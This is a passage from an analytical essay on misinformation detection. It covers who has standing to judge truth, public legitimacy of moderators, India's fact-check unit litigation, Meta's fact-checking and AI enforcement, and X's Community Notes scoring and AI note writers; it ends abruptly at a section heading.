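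Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied in 2015 that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from selected examples, and that leading American fact-checkers usually reached the same conclusion when they examined the same claim. This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness but a weaker one to the charge of bias, because fact-checkers who share sources and assumptions can all be wrong together, as many were about how firmly to reject the laboratory claim. However, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues cite a comparison of two major American organisations that seldom examined the same statements and agreed little on ambiguous ones, such as those rated "mostly true" or "mostly false".

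Both sides are right about different claims. Records can settle whether the ministry recalled every batch, and a fact-checker's politics should not affect the answer, but whether the ministry has mismanaged the vaccination programme depends on what one expects of a ministry. A detector that checks only the first kind of claim, and can return "no evidence yet", avoids most of Uscinski and Butler's objections. However, it can assess far fewer political claims, which are the ones people most want checked.

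### Who is harmed, and at which stage

Standing also depends on how an arbiter treats the people its decisions affect. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, adapt a theory of informational justice by the philosopher Kay Mathiesen, which asks what people are owed when they seek information, supply it or appear in it. They distinguish four groups, each with its own claim to fair treatment:

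- People who post have a claim to take part in discussion on equal terms (participatory justice).
- People whom a post describes have a claim to a fair and accurate portrayal (recognitional justice).
- Readers have a claim to information as good as other readers get (distributive justice).
- People who supply evidence, such as users who report posts and fact-checkers who examine them, have a claim to the credibility they deserve (epistemic justice).

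One person can belong to several groups. The pharmacist posts, reads, and supplies evidence when she reports the hoax.

| Stage | How an error arises | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing claims to check | The designers define "worth checking" as what interests the general public, so a hoax aimed at an immigrant community scores low | Readers in that community, the people the hoax describes, and those who reported it |
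| Finding evidence | The detector searches only "trusted" sources, which seldom cover that community | Its readers, and local experts whose evidence the detector ignores |
| Reaching a verdict | The detector passes a false post | Readers, and the people the post describes |
| Reaching a verdict | The detector flags an accurate post | The person who posted it, and readers who lose it |

Coverage is very uneven at the evidence stage. Neumann and colleagues count about 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people in North America, 25 in Africa and 19 in Asia. Mistakes at one stage also carry over to the next. If a group's rumours rarely reach a fact-checker, a matcher will have few past verdicts to find. The harm can be extreme. Neumann and colleagues cite a case in India in which WhatsApp rumours led a mob to murder the people the rumours described.

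Fairness to one group can harm another. When American conservatives complained that Facebook's labels were biased against them, the company reportedly relaxed its standards for some conservative sources. The change addressed the complaint of the people posting, but it made conservative readers, whom nobody had consulted, more likely to see misinformation.

Average error rates hide all of this. A false positive rate of 5% could mean 2% for five-sixths of users and 20% for the remaining sixth. Neumann and colleagues therefore propose comparing error rates between groups at every stage. They didn't test a working misinformation detector. Their closest evidence is that hate-speech detectors disproportionately mark posts in African American English as toxic. Auditors would also need to know which group each user belongs to, and guessing someone's gender or ethnicity from their posts can itself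 do harm.

### The case for each arbiter

A platform can act on a post within seconds and see how fast it is spreading. But it earns money from attention, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out that misinformation attracts plenty of it. They add that platforms tend to apply one policy to billions of people in very different political circumstances. In the platform's defence, any ranking of posts promotes some claims over others, so a platform that declines to judge truth still chooses what people see, using other criteria.

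Professional fact-checkers can phone a ministry to check a claim, which software and volunteers generally don't do. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, note that checking a claim often means creating new knowledge by contacting experts or witnesses. Fact-checking organisations also disclose their sources and funding and have correction policies. But there were only 439 independent projects worldwide in May 2024, and they are unelected and choose what to examine. Meta cited bias when it announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnerships with them. Augenstein and colleagues reply that choosing the most harmful claims is a defensible bias, and that there is no evidence that it suppressed authentic accounts, apart from the platforms' own recent allegations. This answers the charge of suppression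 better than the complaint that fact-checkers examine one party's statements more often than the other's.

Users have a democratic claim to decide together whether a post is false. Community Notes uses a bridging algorithm, which shows a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. This approach treats facts as things people can agree on, whereas fact-checkers treat them as things to discover from evidence. Augenstein and colleagues ask whether democratic legitimacy and truth can coexist in moderation. They also worry that, because raters seldom agree on divisive political questions, a correct note with a clear verdict may never appear. But crowds can judge well. Neumann and colleagues cite a study, largely of American political claims, in which the average rating from a small, politically balanced group of laypeople correlated highly with that of professional fact-checkers.

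Leaving the decision to individuals respects their autonomy and removes no one's post. But their judgement is fallible. In research that Augenstein and colleagues summarise, paid online workers generally overestimated how truthful claims were and were overconfident in their assessments. A parent's decision about a vaccine also affects other people's children. Individuals can take advice and still decide for themselves, but a person who takes that advice from a chatbot relies on a company's choice of training data and sources, which again raises the question of the company's standing.

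The state has a strong claim to standing on some facts. The health ministry, for example, knows better than anyone whether it ordered a recall. Its evidence is therefore valuable, but it is poorly placed to rule on a post about its own actions.

### Whom the public accepts

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 93 American Facebook users saw real posts that people disagreed about, including some about vaccines and electoral fraud. Each participant saw four decisions to keep or remove a post, which the researchers attributed at random to paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants then rated the process for trust, fairness and similar qualities on a combined scale with a range of 20 points.

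Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. The study found no reliable difference between contractors and any other arbiter. Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered much more, with a difference of up to 7.4 points. While 51% named the algorithm the most impartial of the four, 34% called it the least trustworthy, often because they thought it lacked human understanding or performed badly. The sample was too small to draw many conclusions about political parties.

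People may mainly approve of decisions they like, so the harder test is whether they accept one they dislike. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues applied this test in a summer 2023 survey of 3,000 Americans, reported in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (2025). They asked participants to imagine disagreeing with an arbiter's decision about whether content was "harmfully misleading", and then to rate its legitimacy on a seven-point scale. Except where noted in the table, the panels had three members who didn't confer, and the lay members needed no qualifications.

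| Arbiter | Estimated legitimacy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Nationally representative lay panel of 30, with a knowledge test and discussion | 4.21 |
| Politically balanced lay panel of 30, with a knowledge test and discussion | 4.15 |
| Experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced lay panel | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative lay panel | 3.45 |
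| Users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Respondents rated the algorithm only 0.19 points above a coin flip. They rated lay panels as highly as experts when the panels had 30 members, a test of news knowledge and a chance to confer. Expanding the panels from 30 to 3,000 members did not raise their ratings. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but still above basic lay panels. When the best version of each was compared, Republicans preferred the improved lay panel to experts who conferred, Democrats preferred the experts, and independents rated the two about equally (4.01 and 3.98). Martel and colleagues point out that Meta's decision to drop professional fact-checkers in the United States may therefore not reflect what even its right-leaning users want.

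Participants gave these ratings to a hypothetical panel and an algorithm they knew nothing about, when far fewer people had asked a chatbot to check anything. Research on human and automated moderators is also more mixed than the table suggests. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) summarises several studies in which users preferred human decision-makers, and others in which whether a human or an automated system decided made no significant difference to perceived fairness, transparency or trust.

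The more recent *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tests AI as an adviser by having participants discuss headlines with language models politically close to or distant from them. When the models labelled headlines correctly, trust in true news rose and trust in false news fell, with only small differences between liberals and conservatives. The study measured belief, so it doesn't show whether participants would give these models any power over posts. People may well take an AI's advice about a headline and still object to its deciding what others can read.

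There is little evidence from outside the United States. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* reports an experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. As in Pan and colleagues' study, users' agreement with the outcome was the most consistent influence on how legitimate they considered the moderation.

Public acceptance matters when deciding how to organise a detector, although it doesn't make a verdict correct: a popular panel could be wrong about the flu vaccine. Martel and colleagues suggest that experts or well-qualified lay panels could set the standards for training and evaluating algorithms, which might transfer some of the panels' legitimacy to a system that can handle the volume of posts. Similarly, some of Pan and colleagues' participants trusted the algorithm on condition that it was built fairly or that people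 could check its decisions.

### When the government is the arbiter

India tried to give its government this role. In April 2023 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology amended its rules to require online platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the "business of the Central Government" that an official fact-check unit had identified as "fake, false or misleading". A platform that ignored the unit risked losing its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for users' posts. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court.

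Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023* reports that the two judges who heard the case disagreed. In January 2024, Justice G.S. Patel held the amendment unconstitutional because it let the government determine the truth about its own affairs. He called the term "misleading" "entirely subjective" and expected platforms to remove doubtful material rather than risk losing their protection. Justice Neela Gokhale thought the challenge was premature because it rested on fears of misuse and the rule only provided for identifying false information. According to Bawa (2026), in *'Important Issue'*, she also found that the rule did not restrict free speech or penalise users.

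Gokhale was right that nobody had yet seen the unit abuse its power, but the incentive Patel described doesn't depend on abuse. Suppose the flu rumour had circulated in India and the ministry, to its embarrassment, had in fact withdrawn one batch. The pharmacist's accurate notice would then concern the government's business, and the unit could call it misleading because it alarmed people. A platform would gain little by defending her. Claim matching could apply that verdict to every copy of the notice in the country within hours, and a more accurate detector would only enforce the government's version more thoroughly.

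The Supreme Court suspended the unit in March 2024 while a third judge considered the case. That September the third judge, Justice A.S. Chandurkar, sided with Patel, and the amendment was struck down. He found that it violated constitutional guarantees, including equality and free expression, and failed the proportionality test.

The government appealed. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to revive the unit in the meantime. Chief Justice Surya Kant said that fake news could damage institutions and that clear guidelines were needed. A lawyer opposing the government argued that rules from 2025 had made the unit redundant. The appeal was still pending in July, according to The Tech Trace's *Edition 34*.

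Indian officials can also have posts removed without a verdict from a fact-check unit, so the government doesn't have to say publicly that a post is false, or why. *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026) describes how they use Section 79(3)(b) of India's Information Technology Act to make Meta and X take down posts, with little transparency or legal recourse for users. Kamra has also challenged Sahyog, the online portal for these orders. On 22 July the Supreme Court put that case and three related ones on hold while it considered taking them over, and on 11 September the Bombay High Court adjourned Kamra's petition indefinitely, as Benwal (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*.

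## Should platforms let detectors label, demote or remove posts?

A platform can label, demote or remove a post it believes to be false. Meta's third-party fact-checking programme, which began in 2016, uses detectors mainly for labels and demotion. Independent fact-checkers judge whether a claim is false, while Meta's software picks out posts for them to check and applies their ratings to copies of those posts.

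### How one rating spreads

Meta's *How fact-checking works* describes the programme outside the United States. Suppose the flu hoax appears on Facebook in Ireland. Meta's software uses signals such as users' reports of "false information" and comments expressing disbelief to predict that the post is misinformation. The post then goes into a queue for fact-checkers, who can also find posts on their own.

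Meta may show the post lower in people's feeds while it waits. The detector alone causes this temporary demotion, because no person has checked the claim yet. The signals are easy to manipulate. The pharmacist's accurate notice could also attract disbelieving comments, especially if a group of vaccine opponents tried to bury it.

A fact-checker then calls the ministry, learns that there was no recall and chooses one of six ratings. Meta responds differently to each rating.

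| Rating | Notice on the post? | Effect on reach | Counts towards account penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or Altered | Yes | Large reduction | Yes |
| Partly False | Yes | Smaller reduction | No |
| Missing Context | Yes | Usually no demotion, but Meta stops recommending the post | No |
| Satire or True | No | None | No |

Meta also warns people who are about to share a post that carries a notice, and tells those who have already shared it. Accounts that repeatedly post content rated False or Altered face penalties for 90 days. According to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, everything the account posts is placed lower, and pages also can't advertise or earn money. A few wrong ratings could therefore lower the placement of posts that nobody has questioned.

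Meta's claim-matching software looks for identical or nearly identical copies of a rated post and adds the same notice to them. According to Instagram's *Reducing the distribution of false information*, a rating on Facebook, Instagram or Threads also applies to identical content on the other two. Meta generally leaves alone posts that make a similar claim in different words. This caution protects the pharmacist, but it also lets whoever wrote the hoax avoid the label by rewriting a sentence.

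Platforms can apply one fact-check to many copies of a post. In the second half of 2024, Meta used over 150,000 fact-checking articles to label and demote more than 27 million items on Facebook in the EU, or about 180 items per article. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, Facebook put warnings on about 50 million items about COVID-19 based on around 7,500 articles, or roughly 6,700 items per article (Facebook, 2020).

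Mistakes multiply in the same way. If fact-checkers got one rating in 200 wrong (a hypothetical rate), the EU total would include about 750 wrong ratings and 135,000 wrongly demoted items. Correcting a rating should clear every copy if the software removes notices as thoroughly as it adds them.

Matching errors are harder to trace. If the software attaches the hoax's rating to the pharmacist's notice, the fact-check is still correct, and the fact-checker may never learn that Meta has applied it to the notice. One wrong match in every thousand would have affected about 27,000 items in the same six months.

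### What Meta ended, and what continues

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace the American part of its fact-checking programme with Community Notes. The Journal (2025), an Irish partner in the programme, reported that Meta was ending its contracts with ten US organisations, out of more than 100 partners worldwide. Meta began testing the notes that March. Three weeks later it started publishing them and closed the American programme, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*.

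Meta also stopped demoting fact-checked posts for American users, except for certain hoaxes, including some commercial ones. Meta's *Community Notes* says that a note does not limit who can see a post or how widely people can share it. A flu hoax could therefore lose most of its audience in Ireland after a False rating but keep its full reach in Ohio, even with a note attached.

The programme continues outside the United States. In January 2026 Indicator, a publication about online deception, confirmed that Meta had renewed many of its foreign contracts until the end of the year, often for significantly lower fees. On 9 September Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, but not in Brazil, its largest market in the region. During the test the notes stay hidden and fact-checking continues as before. Meta intends to publish the notes and move away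 from fact-checkers in those countries once it is confident that the notes work, but it has given no date. It says that nothing changes elsewhere "at this time". Meta has made no public commitment for 2027 to fact-checkers whose contracts end in December 2026.

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected to replacing fact-checking with Community Notes. It said the two systems serve "distinct purposes" (Geo News, *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). The Board had already advised against introducing notes in countries with high polarisation, long conflicts or organised disinformation networks. The International Fact-Checking Network says that Nicaragua, El Salvador, Ecuador and Venezuela each fit at least one of those descriptions (Engadget, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers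 are worried*, 2026).

Notes may also leave gaps in coverage. When Indicator checked Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025, only 3.0% carried a corrective note. Meta replied that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did under the old American programme. Both figures can be right if contributors and professional fact-checkers mostly choose different posts.

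### Meta's plan to rely more on AI

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that it would use AI for more of its content enforcement. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the company will rely less on moderators from contractors such as Accenture, and that its new tools are built on large language models. The change will take several years. Meta said in its announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, that it would make the change only once the new systems "consistently perform better than our current methods".

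Meta says people will still make the riskiest and most complex decisions, including reports to law enforcement and appeals over accounts, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. Experts will also design the systems and measure their performance. RTÉ reports that on the same day, Meta introduced an AI assistant that can show users why it took down their content.

The examples in the announcement are graphic images, drug sales and scams, and don't include misinformation. However, the new systems will enforce Meta's Community Standards, under which it still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. The plan could therefore cover these removals. It doesn't obviously affect the fact-checking programme, whose partners rate claims but don't remove posts.

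Meta says that in early tests its new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer errors (TechCrunch, *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*). This improvement may not carry over to misinformation. A reviewer can usually recognise solicitation from the message itself, but to judge the flu hoax, the reviewer also has to know what the ministry did that morning.

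### What Meta's error figure measures

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) seems to show that automated removal is accurate enough. Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. The rate stayed about the same in the following quarter, apart from a brief period when a bug more than doubled false positives.

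Meta presents this figure as data on "enforcement precision", but precision is the share of removals that were correct. Meta divided its wrong removals by everything people posted, including posts that no detector would flag, so the figure would look small even if a large share of removals were mistakes.

Two platforms could publish the same rate of wrongful removals per post even if mistakes make up very different shares of their removals. Suppose each wrongly removes 1,000 of every million posts, or 0.1%, and catches 90% of the posts that break its rules. If 1% of posts on the first platform break the rules, it makes 9,000 correct removals per million posts, and one removal in ten is a mistake. If only 0.1% of posts on the second break the rules, it makes 900 correct removals, and more than half of its removals are mistakes. A violation rate of 0.1% is realistic for some rules, since Meta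 estimates the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11%.

Meta's true rate of wrong removals may be well below 0.1%, but that ceiling allows up to 100 million of them for every 100 billion items. The figure also combines all of Meta's rules, so it doesn't isolate errors on misinformation, and it leaves out wrong labels and demotions. To judge the plan for AI enforcement, outsiders would need to know how many posts Meta removed under each rule and what share of a random sample of those removals a careful second reviewer would reverse.

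### What labels do to belief and sharing

Cameron Martel and a colleague ran the largest experiments on warning labels, with over 14,000 Americans (Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*). Participants saw true and false headlines, and half also saw fact-checkers' warnings on the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing of them by about 25%. Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, sharing still fell by more than 16%.

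These are relative reductions, so if 40% of people would otherwise believe the flu hoax, about 29% would still believe it with a label. The experiments tested correct labels. A wrong label would probably make people doubt an accurate post too, and at the 15% precision in the earlier platform example, most labels would be wrong. The results therefore provide much stronger support for labels based on a fact-checker's rating than for labels a detector applies by itself.

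Tests of automated labels have been smaller. In *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels*, Lim and Perrault (2024) showed 200 participants political posts with warnings attributed to automated fact-checkers. A generic warning made people less willing to comment on or share a post, but no less willing to "like" it. Adding reasons for the warning made the effects inconsistent, and the researchers suspect that some reasons encouraged people to engage. A platform still owes the poster a reason, but it can't assume a more detailed label will work better on readers.

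Evidence from real platforms also suggests that warnings and notes reduce sharing, though the effect is smaller where researchers had a good comparison. Meta reports that 47% of Facebook users in the EU who start to share fact-checked content give up after a warning. Some would have given up anyway, and Meta gives no figure for people who saw no warning. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that attaching a note on X reduced reposts by 11.6% over a post's whole life.

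Labels can also affect the posts that don't have them. If readers are used to seeing warnings on false posts, they may assume that a post without one has passed a check, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. The "AI-Generated" labels that Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested had a similar effect on false claims with unlabelled images. Meta's narrow matching could cause the same problem, because a reworded copy of the flu hoax would circulate without a warning alongside labelled copies. A broader matcher would label more of the copies, but it would also label more notices that are accurate. A platform can reduce the risk without adding such errors by telling readers that it has not checked most posts.

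### What demotion and removal achieve

Outsiders find it hard to study demotion because platforms don't disclose which posts they demote or by how much. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cage, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than most studies. One of the researchers worked as a fact-checker at AFP in France for 18 months from December 2021 and recorded 944 false or doubtful stories that the AFP team considered. The team fact-checked some of them. The researchers compared these with the stories it left aside, for example because it had no time or couldn't find definitive evidence.

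In one study, fact-checking reduced the circulation of misinformation on Facebook by about 8%. The whole effect came from stories rated "False", which receive the strongest demotion and the most prominent label. People whose posts appeared in fact-checked stories also became less likely to share misinformation later. The 8% therefore combines the effects of demotion, labelling and changes in users' behaviour, and demotion alone may account for only part of it. The reduction is modest compared with what Meta describes as a dramatic cut in distribution, probably because many people see a post before a fact-checker has rated it.

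The same study found that publishing a fact-check more than doubled the rate at which people deleted their posts. This is welcome when the rating is right, but a wrong rating will lead some people to delete accurate posts. Meta can't restore those posts by correcting the rating, so the effects of a label may not always be reversible.

Removal has a clearer effect on the number of posts than on the attention they get. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) compared activity after Facebook tightened its vaccine policies with projections from earlier trends. Posts fell by 51% on anti-vaccine pages and 63% in anti-vaccine groups. Engagement with the pages fell by 37% on average. But in eight of the months between November 2020 and November 2021, it was within the range that the earlier trend predicted, so people who wanted this material apparently still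 found plenty of it.

Posts on pro-vaccine pages also fell, by 26%, which the researchers treat as an unintended consequence of the policy. A detector that confuses posts about a false claim with posts that make it would be expected to cause such a drop, but a projection can't rule out that some pages posted less for other reasons. Pro-vaccine groups showed no significant change.

Platforms also have to keep removing new copies and similar posts. Čejková (2026), in *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, describes an AI-generated news report on Czech Facebook that announced the death of a prominent cardiologist and then showed him promoting a miracle cure. The video was taken down after a Czech fact-checking project flagged it, but the profile that posted it is active again and spreading similar material. Čejková would hold platforms responsible for repeated spread and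 require them to show that their measures work.

Platforms can also restore whole accounts. In November 2026, Meta restored Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group it had banned, to Facebook and Instagram, as IBTimes UK's *Meta Quietly Restores Once-Banned Anti-Vaccine Group as US Loses Measles-Free Status* (2026) reports. A platform can reverse a ban because it has changed its policy or because it has found a mistake. It should tell its engineers which, since a detector or reviewer needs correcting only if there was a mistake.

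### The fabricated video of an attack on Israel

During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a fabricated video purporting to show an attack on Israel circulated on Meta's platforms. The Oversight Board used the case to examine how Meta handles deceptive AI-generated content, and on 10 March 2026 it issued seven recommendations. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, goes through Meta's reply of 8 May and argues the Board's side.

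The Board started from the principle that platforms shouldn't restrict a post merely because it is AI-generated or misleading. They also have to weigh the harm it is likely to cause. A synthetic-media detector can't do this, because it would give the same score to a fake missile strike and an equally realistic film trailer. Its output can support a label, but demoting or removing a post also requires a judgement about what viewers will believe and do.

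The Board asked Meta to create a separate Community Standard for AI-generated content, but Meta declined. Mansour calls this a missed opportunity for clarity. Meta could still improve its labels without a separate standard, so the refusal matters less than it may seem.

The Board also wanted Meta to flag misinformation that risks imminent harm in a crisis without depending only on outside partners. Meta said it already does this. Before critical events, it draws on experts to prepare a list of "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims", which helps it enforce the policy at scale. Mansour objects that such a list covers only crises that Meta can predict. It could include "polling stations have closed early", but could hardly include a fake video of an unexpected strike. A claim that is false when experts review it may also come true later. For example, a list that included "the ministry has recalled a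 flu vaccine" would become dangerous once the ministry recalled a batch.

Meta described three recommendations as partly implemented. It is exploring better detection tools, more robust watermarks and stronger content credentials, which are records attached to a file that show its origin and editing history. It is still assessing whether the last two recommendations are feasible. One asks Meta to apply its "High Risk" and "High Risk AI" labels more often and more consistently, and the other asks it to publish the penalties for users who fail to disclose AI-made content. Mansour notes that a few earlier recommendations have stayed at this stage for more than two years.

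Labels are the most urgent of these, because a fabricated war video does most of its damage within days. But if Meta applies "High Risk AI" labels more often without a better detector, it will also label more genuine footage.

### When a real photograph gets an AI label

In 2024 photographers complained that Meta had put "Made with AI" labels on real photographs. Some had only retouched a picture with software that recorded the use of an AI tool in the file, and Meta's systems read that record. That July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". AI had played some part in these pictures, but the original label could easily lead viewers to conclude that the whole scene was invented.

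Detectors that estimate whether footage is AI-made can be wrong. Suppose people post 10,000 clips from a war and 1,000 of them are AI-made. A detector that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real clips would label 800 fakes and 450 real clips, so more than a third of its labels would be wrong. People whose footage of a real attack was labelled would then have to prove that the attack happened. Mansour warns that seeing so many fakes already leads people to doubt genuine reporting, and a platform's label on real footage would give them a stronger reason to doubt it.

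A more specific label would prevent some of this harm. "The creator disclosed the use of AI", "This file contains a Google AI watermark" and "Our software estimates that AI made this video" differ greatly in strength, and a viewer who sees only "AI" can't tell them apart. During a conflict, a person should examine footage before the platform labels it based only on an estimate. An AI label should never trigger demotion by itself.

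### Safeguards for each action

Removal is the most severe of the three actions and labeling is usually the mildest, but a mistaken demotion is the hardest for the poster to discover. Reversing any of these actions takes time, and the delay matters much more for a time-sensitive post, such as a recall notice, than for a history lesson.

| Action | Harm from a mistake | What a reversal cannot restore | Safeguards |
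|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Readers doubt an accurate post and the person who wrote it | The trust of readers who never return, and posts that people deleted themselves | A link to the evidence, narrow matching, and correction of every copy |
| Demotion | Few people see the post, and the poster may not know why | The hours or days when the post was useful | Notice to the poster, a short time limit before human review, and audits of random samples |
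| Removal | Nobody can read the post or dispute it in public | Lost time, and income or followers if the account is also suspended | A narrow rule based on harm, a human decision on each new claim, and full restoration, including of the account's standing |

Platforms can reasonably let a detector rank which posts a fact-checker sees first, since a mistake there mostly wastes time. They can also let it extend a fact-checker's label to nearly identical copies, if they regularly check a sample of the matches. A person needs to judge new claims before they are labelled, because the evidence that labels work comes mainly from cases in which the label was right.

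Demoting a post before a person has rated it is harder to justify. It makes sense for a few hours when the post is spreading fast and could lead someone to skip a vaccination or take a poison. After that, the platform should lift the demotion automatically unless a person has confirmed it, so that a shortage of reviewers doesn't make it permanent. Even when the demotion is brief, the platform should notify the poster and provide a way to contest it.

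A detector should remove a post without human review only if it closely copies one that a person has already judged dangerous. Even then, the platform should set a higher threshold than it uses for labels and exempt posts that quote the claim to refute it. The fall in posts on pro-vaccine pages suggests how much accurate material can be lost under a removal policy.

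## Can AI write the corrections while users decide which ones appear?

X, then Twitter, began testing Community Notes in January 2021. Volunteers wrote the notes, and users' ratings determined which ones appeared. In September 2025 X admitted the first AI note writer, an automated account that proposes notes for human contributors to rate. By May 2026, AI wrote about half of the notes on display. Unlike Meta's fact-checking programme, Community Notes has no professional ruling on each claim, and a detector's score alone can't put a note on a post. Quartz reported that Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of Community Notes, promised before the change that "the decision on what's helpful enough to show still comes down to humans".

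### How the bridging algorithm works

Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the software records these ratings as 1, 0.5 or 0. If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp could publish whatever notes it liked. The bridging algorithm instead separates a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one camp. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the formula that X's main scoring model uses to predict each rating:

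predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The rater intercept is higher for people who rate generously. The rater factor and note factor are positions on a scale that runs from one viewpoint to its opposite. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after the formula accounts for generosity and shared views. Every hour, the software recalculates the values that best fit all the ratings. X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

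Suppose contributors propose two notes under the flu hoax. One reads, "The ministry has recalled no flu vaccine. This photo shows a delivery three years ago." The other reads, "More lies from anti-vaccine cranks. There was no recall." Ana and Ben rate both notes. The overall mean is 0.20 and each rater's intercept is 0.05, but Ana's factor is 0.6 and Ben's is −0.6.

| Note | Note intercept | Note factor | Ana's predicted rating | Ben's predicted rating |
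|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.06 = 0.76 | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.45 − 0.06 = 0.64 |
| Insulting | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.36 = 0.76 | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 − 0.36 = 0.04 |

If nine in ten raters shared Ana's views, both notes would win a majority vote, but the algorithm would show only the neutral one. Both notes are true, so accuracy does not directly affect the result.

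The algorithm also holds back notes with few ratings by pulling every note's intercept towards zero. If *k* people have rated a note, and on average they found it *r* more helpful than the rest of the formula predicts, its intercept is roughly *r* × *k* / (*k* + 9), as if about nine more people had found it exactly as helpful as predicted. When *r* is 0.6, ten ratings give an intercept of only 0.32, and the note needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. When *r* is 0.5, it needs 36.

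This makes it harder for a handful of friends to publish a note, but it also leaves many well-liked notes unseen. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that passed every other check in the main model and fell short only on the intercept. About a third of them would have passed if more people had rated them as favourably as the earlier raters did. But 69% of the older notes in that third received no more ratings from established contributors after three days.

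The formula is only part of the system. In late 2025, X added another scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. A note's status can change for two weeks, and then X locks it.

### Why speed matters

A note can't prevent reposts made before it appears. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* found that reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached, but by only 11.6% over a post's whole life. The 46% figure is as reported by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a paper by X's Community Notes staff. The two estimates are compatible if about three-quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared.

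Miller and colleagues also cite a study in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that users deleted them. The effect across the whole platform is weaker. Laprevotte cites a study that found only limited reductions in engagement with misinformation as X expanded the programme, and other research in which notes appeared an average of 26 hours after the post. An AI writer that drafts a note within minutes could therefore prevent a lot of sharing, but only if people also rate the note quickly.

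### How X admits AI note writers

Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can set up an AI writer, but it has to pass a test before contributors see its notes. Miller and colleagues describe three requirements for its 50 most recent test notes:

- At least 95% must have links that work.
- At least 98% must get past a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- Enough of them must score well on ClaimOpinion, a model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful from whether it addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion. At least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of notes that X has shown, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

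None of these requirements concerns whether the note is true. A calm, well-linked note saying the ministry had recalled no vaccine could pass even if the ministry had recalled one. Of the 65 accounts that started the test, 32 later published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active when Miller and colleagues counted.

X then limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, based on its hit rate, which is the number of its recent notes that X has shown, minus the number that raters have rejected, divided by all its recent notes. The main calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. If raters have rejected eight of the writer's last ten decided notes, the limit falls to two a day. Human writers' average hit rate, calculated in a similar way, is only 1.4%, because raters reject nearly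 as many of their notes as they approve. An AI writer with that hit rate could submit about five notes a day.

AI writers also can't choose freely which posts to correct. They choose from four feeds, which X fills according to how strongly users have signalled that a post needs a note. The smallest feed receives about 430 posts a day, each of which several users have asked X to correct. The largest receives about 24,400 a day, and a post can enter it after one indirect signal, such as a user asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. Posts typically enter the largest feed about three hours after they are published and the smallest after about ten hours. Most posts in the largest feed don't need a note, so X opens it only to writers with a strong recent record.

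### How the platform's own AI writer works

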